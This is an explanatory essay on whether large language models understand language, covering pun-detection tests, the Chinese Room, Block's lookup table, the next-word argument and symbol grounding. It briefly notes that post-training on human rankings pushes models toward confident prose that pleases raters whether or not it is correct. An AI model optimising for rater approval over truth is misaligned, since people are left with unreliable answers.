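# Human-like output and human understanding in AI systems: what the tests show

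## What AI systems produce and what "understanding" can mean

Whether a machine that uses language well also understands it is an old question in philosophy, and large language models have made parts of it testable. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. It first learns to predict text, and further training teaches it to answer questions, reason and carry out tasks. René Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said in its presence (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Models now do roughly that, and researchers disagree about what it shows. In a 2022 survey of specialists in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense (cited in van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,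 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

*Jokes Aside* (De Ponte, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to explain the joke "What do you call it when Batman skips church? Christian Bale!" ChatGPT replied that Christian Bale played Batman, that a Christian is someone who might go to church, and that "bails" is slang for skipping. It attributed the humor to the double meaning and the similar sound. A person could probably add little to this explanation.

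Still, people who can explain a joke usually also notice when somebody spoils it. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) tested whether AI models notice. It took puns such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" (drag on) and replaced the word that carries the pun with one of similar meaning ("wyvern") or with something that sounds similar ("brag gone"). GPT-4o, a now-dated OpenAI model from 2024 and the best of the seven tested, still called about two thirds of the sound-alike versions puns. GPT-4o could explain puns without reliably noticing when they were missing.

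### How a model is made

Training starts with an enormous amount of text: websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. Software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. One common scheme, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, show, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". In pretraining, the model receives a run of tokens and gives a probability to every possible next one:

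P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. After "To be or not to", a model that gives "be" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and a model that gives it 0.01 gets about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this across the whole collection. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or arithmetic. The network learns regularities that lower the penalty, and these can be deep or shallow.

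The network turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers revise using the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier. The model writes by choosing a next token, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers put it through post-training. They train it on sample requests paired with good responses. They also have people rank alternative responses and train the model toward the kind the raters preferred, which is not always the correct kind. For mathematics and code, a program can score the responses. In one widely used method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model writes several answers to the same problem,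 a checker scores each one +1 or −1, and training shifts the model toward the answers that scored better than the others.

Reasoning models get further training of this sort so that they write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on its own partial results. Keller and Eisenmann report gains on tasks that involve logic and relations between things.

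At the end of 2026, systems built in this way write essays and stories in prose that readers often prefer to people's when they do not know who wrote it. They also describe images, tell passable jokes, and write code that goes into use. Many work as agents, in which a surrounding program lets the model search the web, run code, check the result and try again without a person's involvement. As Keller and Eisenmann note, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, a Quanta Magazine podcast episode from August 2026, discusses more recent breakthroughs that mathematicians made with AI's help.

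### Four senses of "understanding"

Does any of this amount to understanding? People who give opposite answers often agree about what the models do and differ over the word.

Some philosophers hold that understanding a thing means being able to deal with it reliably, including in unfamiliar cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites Alison Hills and Henk de Regt for their emphasis on handling new circumstances and working out what would happen if things were different. Behavior is the right evidence for this kind of understanding, as long as the cases really are new. A model that understands puns in this sense should cope with a new one and reject one that has been altered so that it no longer works. Occasional mistakes don't matter much, since people make them too, but it matters a good deal if the model makes mistakes whenever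 someone changes an irrelevant detail.

Other philosophers care about how an answer is produced. A pupil who has memorized a hundred sums and a pupil who has learned to add will give the same answers on a test of those sums, but most people would say that only the second understands addition. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of understanding as "seeing connections", and the epistemologist Jonathan Kvanvig describes it as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Beckmann and Queloz apply this idea to models and distinguish three levels of internal organization. A model may have an internal feature that brings together many descriptions of one thing, such as all the ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. It may link such features into facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It may also replace a store of memorized cases with a compact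 procedure that covers them all, as the second pupil did.

Evidence for this sense has to come from inside the model. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the model's internal activity. They can then change that activity and see whether the output changes as predicted. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the idea with the false-belief test from child psychology. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and someone moves it to the green one while he is out. Suppose researchers find the activity that encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, and switch it from blue to green. If the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, it was probably using that information rather than merely storing it. A skeptic can accept such a result and still object to calling it understanding, because Kvanvig's "grasping" is something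 a thinker does, and a network might contain connections without anyone grasping them.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad would want more than reliable behavior and good inner organization. He would also want grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. He posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find each word defined by more Chinese words they didn't understand. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models, arguing that a system can't learn what text means from text alone because it has no access to what the text is about.

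Some of the relevant evidence is about whether the model learned only from text or also from images and feedback from its own actions. The rest of the disagreement is about theories of meaning. Millière and Buckner describe the best-known alternative, which draws on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. On this account, a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that leads back to an original naming, and speakers can join the chain while knowing very little about the thing. A model that learns from human writing might join it too. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its word "church" refers to churches.

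Understanding can also mean the feeling of having got it, as when the two readings of the riddle fall into place for the listener. John Searle came close to making conscious experience the criterion for understanding, since he held that only a being capable of conscious states can mean or understand anything. His Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, is persuasive because readers imagine themselves in that person's position. There is much less evidence about this feeling than about the other senses of understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues list models' reports about themselves, which researchers generally regard as weak evidence, and comparisons of model designs with features that theories of consciousness treat as signs of it. They find no agreed measure. Self-reports are weak evidence because the training text is full of people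 describing what it is like to understand something, so a model could produce such a description whether or not it felt anything.

In people these four things mostly occur together, which is probably why the single word "understanding" has been enough. They may not occur together in a machine, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

### Other ways to reach a right answer

Most of the available evidence consists of test results, which must be interpreted carefully even when the question is only about reliable ability. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. A child may know where Maxi will look and still fail the test because she misunderstands the question.

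With models, too, the result of a test can depend on how the question is asked. In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave models captioned pictures. Some were puns, such as two pears holding hands above the words "We make a great pear", and others were close copies without the pun. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only whether a picture was a pun, it correctly rejected 38 percent of the copies of sound-alike puns. When they also asked it to name the words involved and explain the joke, it rejected 91 percent of the same copies, but it also missed more of the real puns. A tester who had asked only the short question would have concluded that GPT-5.1 can barely tell a pun from a non-pun.

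Test scores can also overstate an AI system's ability if the system relies on a shortcut, a surface cue that yields right answers without the ability being tested. In a standard collection of puns, Zangari and Marcuzzo found 173 test sentences with stock phrasings such as "Old … never die, they just …", and 171 of them were puns, so spotting the phrase is enough to get nearly all of them right. Leaving them out lowered the models' scores by only two or three percent, so these phrasings explain little of the models' success on that collection. But the researchers also wrote new sentences in which the same phrasings led to a pun only half the time. One without a pun was "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic." On the new sentences, every model mistook non-puns for puns more often.

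Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, matched people on false-belief tests that researchers had collected from earlier studies. Critics replied that those tests had probably been in its training text. Keller and Eisenmann describe a check by Michal Kosinski, who had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, so stored answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result is weaker evidence against a stored template, because a new story about a hidden object still has the same structure as the old ones.

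The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest on the Quanta Magazine episode, argues that science still lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Part of the difficulty is that a test supports a claim of understanding only so far as it rules out other ways of reaching the same output. These are the main ones:

- The model may have memorized the answer. New questions help, and so does a search of the training data where developers make it public.
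- It may have used a shortcut. Testers can look for one by writing items where the cue is present and the right answer is different.
- A person may have done some of the work. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that he was reacting to small movements of the questioner. With a model, the help may lie in a leading question, in hints along the way, or in a user who tries twenty times and shows the best result.
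- The judge may be easily pleased. Fluent, confident prose makes a good impression, and post-training on human rankings pushes models toward whatever makes one. Judges can also err the other way and dismiss an ability because a machine reaches it by an unfamiliar route, or hold it to a standard that people would not meet.

Excluding all four would make a strong case for reliable ability. It would provide little evidence about grounding or felt comprehension, and only indirect evidence about inner organization, by making cruder mechanisms less likely.

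The explanation of the Batman riddle rules out none of the four. The riddle has a stock form and may well have appeared in the training text with an explanation attached. Asking the system to explain it signalled that there was something to explain, and nobody graded the reply blind.

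## The Chinese Room, the lookup table and the next-word argument

Better tests would rule out more of these alternatives, but some philosophers argue that no test of behavior could be enough, because a machine could behave perfectly and still understand nothing. John Searle and Ned Block each made this case with a thought experiment around 1980. People often make a third argument about language models, based on how developers train them.

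### Searle's Chinese Room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, even though the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could answer questions like this because they had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

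John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers, but he knows none of this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

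In the next part, which retellings often leave out, the same people give him stories in English and he answers questions about those too. Nobody could tell from the answers alone which language he understands, but he finds it "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

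The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle published a more general version of the argument in 1984. In it, "syntax" means the forms of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about.

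4. Programs are purely syntactic.
5. Human minds have semantic content.
6. Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics.
7. So programs by themselves are not enough for minds.

Searle used the Chinese Room to support premise 6. He concluded only that nothing could understand solely because it was running the right program. He thought it obvious that machines could think, since brains are machines and brains think. He also allowed that an artificial brain might think, perhaps even one with a different chemistry.

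### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, along with the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. People who give this reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They deny premise 2 because, in their view, he isn't the system that runs the program, just as a processor isn't a whole computer.

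Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and symbols and does all the work in his head, without the room. The man is now the whole system, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concluded that nothing in the man understands Chinese. He also thought that the systems reply would imply that a stomach understands, since it too takes something in, transforms it and produces an output. Defenders can answer that a stomach, unlike the room, would not respond appropriately to a new question.

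The step from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing in Searle understands" is weak. The philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out that parts of people's brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, even when those people couldn't solve them. The philosopher David Cole imagined asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and where it lives. The answers would not describe Searle. If anyone understands those questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply. Its defenders reject premise 1 because they think running a program might create understanding without giving it to whatever runs the program.

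Searle had already considered a similar reply. He wrote that the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle comes after which. He was right that the only reason to credit the Chinese part with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and that whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. The systems reply exposes a gap in his argument, but it provides no independent reason to think that the system understands.

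Other critics accept what Searle says about a computer in a closed room but propose putting the computer in a robot. With a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with, its symbols might come to stand for things in the world. These critics can accept all the numbered premises, agree that a program alone is not enough, and still hold that a computer with the right connections to the world could understand. Searle remarked that they have already given up strong AI, since understanding would then take more than a program.

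Searle also thought putting the program in a robot would make no difference. Some of the symbols reaching the man might come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back might move its legs, but he wouldn't know this, and to him they would just be more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot is the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, and that it doesn't follow that every kind would fail. But Fodor couldn't say what the right kind was. The robot reply therefore doesn't refute Searle's argument about programs, but it limits what the argument can prove about machines. How much contact with the world is needed for meaning is a separate dispute.

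A third group of critics would change the program so that it simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the story and answers the questions. They argue that we couldn't deny that the machine understands without also denying that she does. These critics reject premise 6 because they think reproducing the right form of activity would be enough for understanding.

In answer, Searle replaced the symbols with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves according to the program. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle found it absurd to say that the man, the pipes or the two together understood Chinese. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

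This answer is weaker than the original story. In the room, Searle could at least report what he himself understood, but with the pipes he relies on readers finding it incredible that plumbing could understand anything. People might find it just as incredible that a brain could understand if they didn't have one. The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

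Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, made the same point with a different case. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would keep talking as before, but if Searle is right, at some point she would stop meaning anything by what she said. It is hard to say when that would happen, or whether she would notice.

### Does the argument survive?

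The general version depends heavily on premise 6, which rests on an intuition about an unfamiliar case. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese but rejected the premise. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. On Pinker's reading, the waves from the magnet are too slow for anyone to see, and a person working through a rule book may likewise be too slow for anyone to recognize what he does as understanding.

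The Churchlands also wanted to replace the lone man with many people, each doing a small share of the work, as neurons do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle responded by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers doing this. He thought they obviously wouldn't understand Chinese, either individually or as a group. The Churchlands could reply that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

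Searle said that the details of the program made no difference, so his argument covers language models as well as Schank's programs. In principle, a person could do a model's arithmetic by hand. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, the person would have to do at least 100 billion multiplications per token, which would take more than 3,000 years at one per second. Intuitions about whether such a slow process could be understanding don't seem very trustworthy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett goes further and argues that intelligence requires speed. Tim Maudlin, also a philosopher, replies that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition on thinking.

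Premise 4 can also be questioned. A program lying on a shelf may be purely syntactic, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which some events cause others. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so nobody can make a cake by following a recipe. Unlike a simulated rainstorm, some imitations do the same job as the original, as an artificial heart does when it pumps blood. Searle assumes that understanding is more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, while his critics assume it is more like pumping, which an artificial device can do.

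Evolution raises a further difficulty for Searle's argument. If two animals behave alike in all circumstances and only one of them understands, natural selection cannot favor the one that does. Searle's defenders could answer that understanding may be how brains came to produce the behavior, even if other machinery would have worked as well. That answer is possible, but it means understanding has no effect that an observer could ever detect.

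*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about the results, 67 percent thought the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18 percent thought it does. These results don't show how many philosophers accept Searle's argument. Someone who agreed with the Churchlands would have voted with the 67 percent and still denied that Searle had shown anything about computers in general.

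The Chinese Room argument doesn't prove that no program could produce understanding. It remains a good challenge to anyone who thinks that some program does, because they have to explain what the program provides beyond the right answers. Advances in AI haven't removed that challenge. Nonzero's newsletter article *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models fatally undermine the argument, but better conversation alone can't do that, because Searle assumed from the start that the machine's answers were perfect.

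The answer also depends on what "understanding" means. Searle stipulates that the room performs reliably, at least with stories, but objects that the symbols mean nothing to the man. Someone who cares only about reliable ability could accept everything Searle says about the man's experience and still call what the room does understanding.

### Block's lookup table

Anyone who accepts the systems reply denies that the Chinese Room is a case of good behavior without understanding. Block's example is harder to reject, because he specifies that almost nothing happens inside the machine.

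In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, which is close to what Searle meant by understanding.

People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a large team listing all those in which at least one party's contributions make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the team might ask each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences.

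Block's lookup-table machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but he thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they provide no evidence that he is good at chess.

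If Block is right, two systems could be equally capable of sensible conversation and only one of them be intelligent, because they produce their replies differently. He did not require everything intelligent to work the way people do. If Martians behaved like humans but processed information very differently, he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He needed only one kind of process that is clearly too simple to count as intelligent, and he proposed searching a list.

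Block said that a machine of the same design would be just as unintelligent if it came together by cosmic accident, so the machine doesn't fail only because people wrote its replies. People could also build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would be its own. Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires.

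He was also less certain about more complicated machines. He described one that works out what a person would say by calculating the path of every particle in her body. He thought it was arguably unintelligent too, but conceded that he had not fully argued for this. The list is a better counterexample because so little happens when the machine looks up a reply.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block estimated that there were 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he called utterly arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation would contain about 100 of them. That makes 10^1500 possible conversations. The calculation is similar for language models, which work with tokens. With 50,000 possible tokens, the number of strings 100 tokens long, or roughly 75 English words, is

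50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 ≈ 10^470

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole string, storing them all would take 10^390 universes.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens on average could sensibly come next at each point, 10^100 strings would remain. Block also described a smaller design, a branching tree that stores one reply to each thing the questioner might say. If the questioner supplies 50 of the 100 tokens, the tree still needs replies to about 10^235 possible inputs.

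Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is, and a coherent counterexample is enough to refute that. He also suggested that the machine might fit inside something the size of a head if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible. Others objected that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length. Block replied that human conversations are limited too, because people die.

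No actual machine could store a list of replies for every possible conversation, so any system that converses well and at length about whatever people bring up must work out most of its replies from something vastly smaller. Its conversation is therefore evidence that it isn't a lookup table. Dennett proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly without the amount of searching growing exponentially. Block answered that this conceded his point, because it sets a condition on the system's internal processing.

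A language model is not a lookup table in Block's sense. One with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which is far too little to hold Block's list of conversations. Millière and Buckner note that models memorize some passages word for word. But models can memorize only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, whereas Block's machine can only print what someone has stored.

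Producing new text doesn't take much understanding, though. Block describes ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. If someone typed "You don't agree with me", it could produce a reply that might be new just by swapping the pronouns and asking why they thought it didn't agree with them. Block suggests that a machine with a modest number of stored conversations and a set of such tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation. This is a more realistic worry about language models than the full lookup table.

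### "It only predicts the next word"

In 1958, the philosopher Peter Winch wrote that understanding Chinese is not a matter of knowing how probable Chinese words are. Today's version of this argument is that a language model learned to predict the next word, so it only predicts words and doesn't understand any of them.

A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on the word "only". Suppose one model identifies what a passage is about, and another uses word patterns that usually go along with that subject. If they give the same probabilities, they get the same penalty in pretraining, so the training goal doesn't favor the first. The training text is also so large that most questions resemble something in it. A system could therefore answer most questions well by interpolating between familiar examples, and its success would not be evidence that it does anything more.

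Filling in such gaps is a form of interpolation, which means making predictions for cases similar to those in the training data. Extrapolation means making predictions for cases with few or no similar examples in that data. Millière and Buckner describe a skeptic who thinks models mostly succeed at interpolation and can't reliably extrapolate. They take this view seriously because superficial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse.

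They are more critical of the short version, which they call the redescription fallacy. They define it as inferring that the models only predict tokens, and therefore can't reason, from the fact that pretraining minimizes errors in next-token prediction. They find two mistakes in this inference.

One problem with the next-word argument is that it leaves out post-training. When training rewards correct solutions to mathematics problems, the goal is no longer to match what someone wrote, so the resulting probabilities are not simply estimates of how a human text would continue. The model still produces one token at a time, but people also type one letter at a time, and that reveals little about what they know.

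The other mistake is to treat the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Take the text "48 × 37 =". A model gets a low penalty if it gives a high probability to "1776". It might have memorized the answer or learned to multiply, and the training goal is the same in both cases. But there are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorize, so a model that could reliably multiply any of them would need some kind of procedure. Similarly, eyes really do see, even though natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants.

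Grammar provides an actual example. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To get this right consistently, a model has to track the subject of the sentence. But a correct answer could also come from having seen many similar sentences, so researchers have controlled what the model sees in training. Millière and Buckner cite work by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other. The models still chose the correct verb in new sentences where many words separated the two. Neither memorized sentences nor a rule that the verb agrees with the nearest noun can explain that result. Training on next-token prediction had produced a more abstract ability, though it concerned grammar rather than meaning, and the test covered only one kind of departure from the training data.

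Some uses of the Chinese Room make a similar mistake, because a true description of the small steps in a process may leave out what the whole process accomplishes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that Searle's reasoning could also be used to argue that people understand nothing, since a brain works by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves. Few would accept that conclusion.

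Facts about training are still relevant. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's ability to produce plausible chess moves is no great mystery if its training text contains thousands of games. Researchers can also prove that the standard design for language models cannot solve certain problems without changes to the design or to how the model works through an answer. Avoiding the fallacy also does not refute the stronger skeptic, who predicts where models will fail. Testing that prediction takes experiments with unfamiliar problems and studies of what happens inside the models.

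Of the three arguments, Block's gives the best reason to think that behavior does not logically guarantee understanding. His machine would pass any conversation test of the planned length, yet it is very hard to believe that it would understand anything. This doesn't show that any actual model lacks understanding, because no actual model works like his machine. Searle's thought experiment doesn't establish his premise 6, which would settle whether models understand for every model. The goal of pretraining can't settle that either. An actual model probably combines memorized passages, tricks of varying quality and some general procedures, and the mixture may well differ by subject.

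## Whether understanding requires contact with the world or felt experience

A model could reach right answers by sound general procedures and still have no contact with the things its words are about and no experience of what the words mean. Many philosophers and linguists think understanding requires both.

### The dictionary and the octopus

When a program prints "hamburger", the people reading it know what a hamburger is. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how the word could mean something to the program as well. Otherwise, he wrote, its meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

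The program is in the position of Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry is correct, but she could look up words forever without learning that any of them refer to horses. If she already spoke English, she might eventually decipher the Chinese, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by matching its patterns to a language and a world she knew. Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese this way as a first language, and a model at the start of pretraining has no first language to draw on.

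People can use a dictionary because they already know some of its words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader needs to know in advance. It treats the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps to define. The arrows form loops, as when "big" is defined as "large" and "large" as "big". A reader who knows at least one word in every loop can learn all the others from their definitions, so experience has to supply only those first meanings.

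Harnad proposed that these first meanings come from the senses. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains that he relied on two basic abilities, telling things apart and identifying them. To tell two animals apart, a system can compare something like copies of what it senses. To identify an animal as a horse, it needs a representation that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from other things. The word "horse" can then name whatever has those features. Once the system has several such names, it can learn others by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognize the first zebra she sees.

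Harnad expected neural networks to learn the features. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that this makes his problem narrower than Searle's. Harnad was criticizing AI built only from symbols and rules, and he thought engineers could solve the problem, whereas Searle meant the Chinese Room to cover neural networks too. Language models are neural networks, but that alone doesn't ground their words, because a network whose only input is text learns to recognize features of text.

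Bender and Koller (2020) raise a similar worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings, so its training data contains only the form of language.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and message each other by undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is excellent at finding patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. It also notices that some words turn up in similar places and may be interchangeable. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

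The octopus handles small talk well, since A and B mostly exchanged those messages for company. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it can't try the design. But B used to praise A's projects, so the octopus sends some praise, and A is pleased. Bender and Koller comment that A alone gives the reply its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no suitable stock reply, and it can't connect "bear" or "stick" to anything that would help it work out a new one. If A survived the bear, she would now discover the deception.

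When Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, its continuations were no help, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. They have an advantage over the octopus, which had overheard only two people and might never have encountered the word "bear". If it had tapped every telegraph cable in the world, it would have picked up advice from hunters and park rangers. A human B who knew bears only from books could have helped too. So the octopus fails partly because it lacks information that text can supply, and a helpful reply wouldn't have shown that it knew what a bear was.

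Bender and Koller also point out that the octopus couldn't pick out the coconut if someone put several objects in front of it. This is a better illustration of missing grounding. More messages about coconuts wouldn't help, because the octopus couldn't connect the words in those messages to anything either.

### How a model's words might have meaning

A concept may get its meaning from its role among other concepts rather than from picking things out. Piantadosi and Hill argue this in a 2022 paper that Millière and Buckner discuss, giving the examples of "justice" and "perpetual motion machine". Nobody can pick out a perpetual motion machine, because none exist, yet the phrase is meaningful. Part of the concept's role is that such a machine would run forever without fuel and would break the laws of physics. People's writing is full of evidence about such roles, so a model could learn them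 from text.

This is a good reply to the claim that a model attaches nothing to its words, because a model that correctly links "rope" to tying, fraying and breaking under too much weight has much of what people know about rope. It is a weaker reply to Harnad, because relations among words can't determine which side "left" refers to. In an exact mirror image of the world, every sentence about left and right in the training text would be true if the two words swapped meanings.

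Ned Block, who described the lookup-table machine, also developed a version of this account of meaning. His version requires more than a text-only model has, because the roles he had in mind connect perception with action. Millière and Buckner raise further difficulties. If a word's meaning depends on all its connections, learning one new fact about coconuts might change the meaning of every word. It is also unclear whether the statistical links a model learns are the same as the inferences that, on this account, give concepts their meaning.

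Other philosophers concede that a model may know very little about what its words refer to. They rely on Saul Kripke's view that a name refers through a chain of use, so even someone who thinks Einstein invented the atomic bomb can refer to Einstein. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could join such a chain if it counts as part of the community of speakers.

Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, and it isn't clear that a model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe several replies to this problem. Koch thinks a model's design can stand in for the intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald regard models as a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human text behind it. This view is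 harder to maintain when a model introduces a new name, such as one for part of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters, because there is no earlier use to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald respond that a model has intentions if they provide the most workable explanation of its behavior.

Inherited reference addresses the worry that a model's words are about nothing, but it does little to show that the model understands them. A photocopy of a letter is about the same things as the letter, even though the photocopier doesn't understand it.

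Mollo and Millière try to show how a model's internal states could be about the world without a reader to interpret them. The difficulty is explaining how such a state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's brain, but occasionally so do bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. To call the frog mistaken about the bee, one has to say what the state is for. In evolutionary terms, it is for detecting flies if frogs have it because it helped their ancestors catch them.

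Training might give a model's states a purpose in a similar way. Pretraining alone seems unsuitable because it favors states that are good for matching text, even when the text is false. If a document claims that the moon is made of cheese, "cheese" is the correct prediction. In post-training, though, people reward answers partly for being true. Mollo and Millière argue that this selects internal states for how well they match the world, and so gives them the function of representing it. If they are right, a model that names the wrong capital for Australia can be mistaken about Australia itself without having eyes or a body.

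Of these replies, Mollo and Millière's is the most direct answer to Harnad, because the meaning would belong to the machine. But raters reward answers they believe and like, which aren't always true, so one could argue that the function of the resulting states is to please raters. The theory also makes meaning depend on history. If an identical set of weights came together by accident, its states would mean nothing, although it would give the same answers. Some philosophers accept that consequence, and others think it refutes the theory.

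### Models that see and act

Many current systems don't learn from text alone. Van Duijn and colleagues use "large language model" to include networks that also process images and commands to other software. Systems trained on these are not language models in Bender and Koller's sense, so the argument that nothing can learn meaning from form alone doesn't apply to them. A model that takes images can tell a photograph of a coconut from one of a mango, which Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't do.

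Bender and Koller also imagined a model trained on a great deal of program code but never on what any program does when it runs. They argued that the model couldn't learn to work out a program's output. Developers now let models run code and receive the results, so this limitation doesn't apply to those models either.

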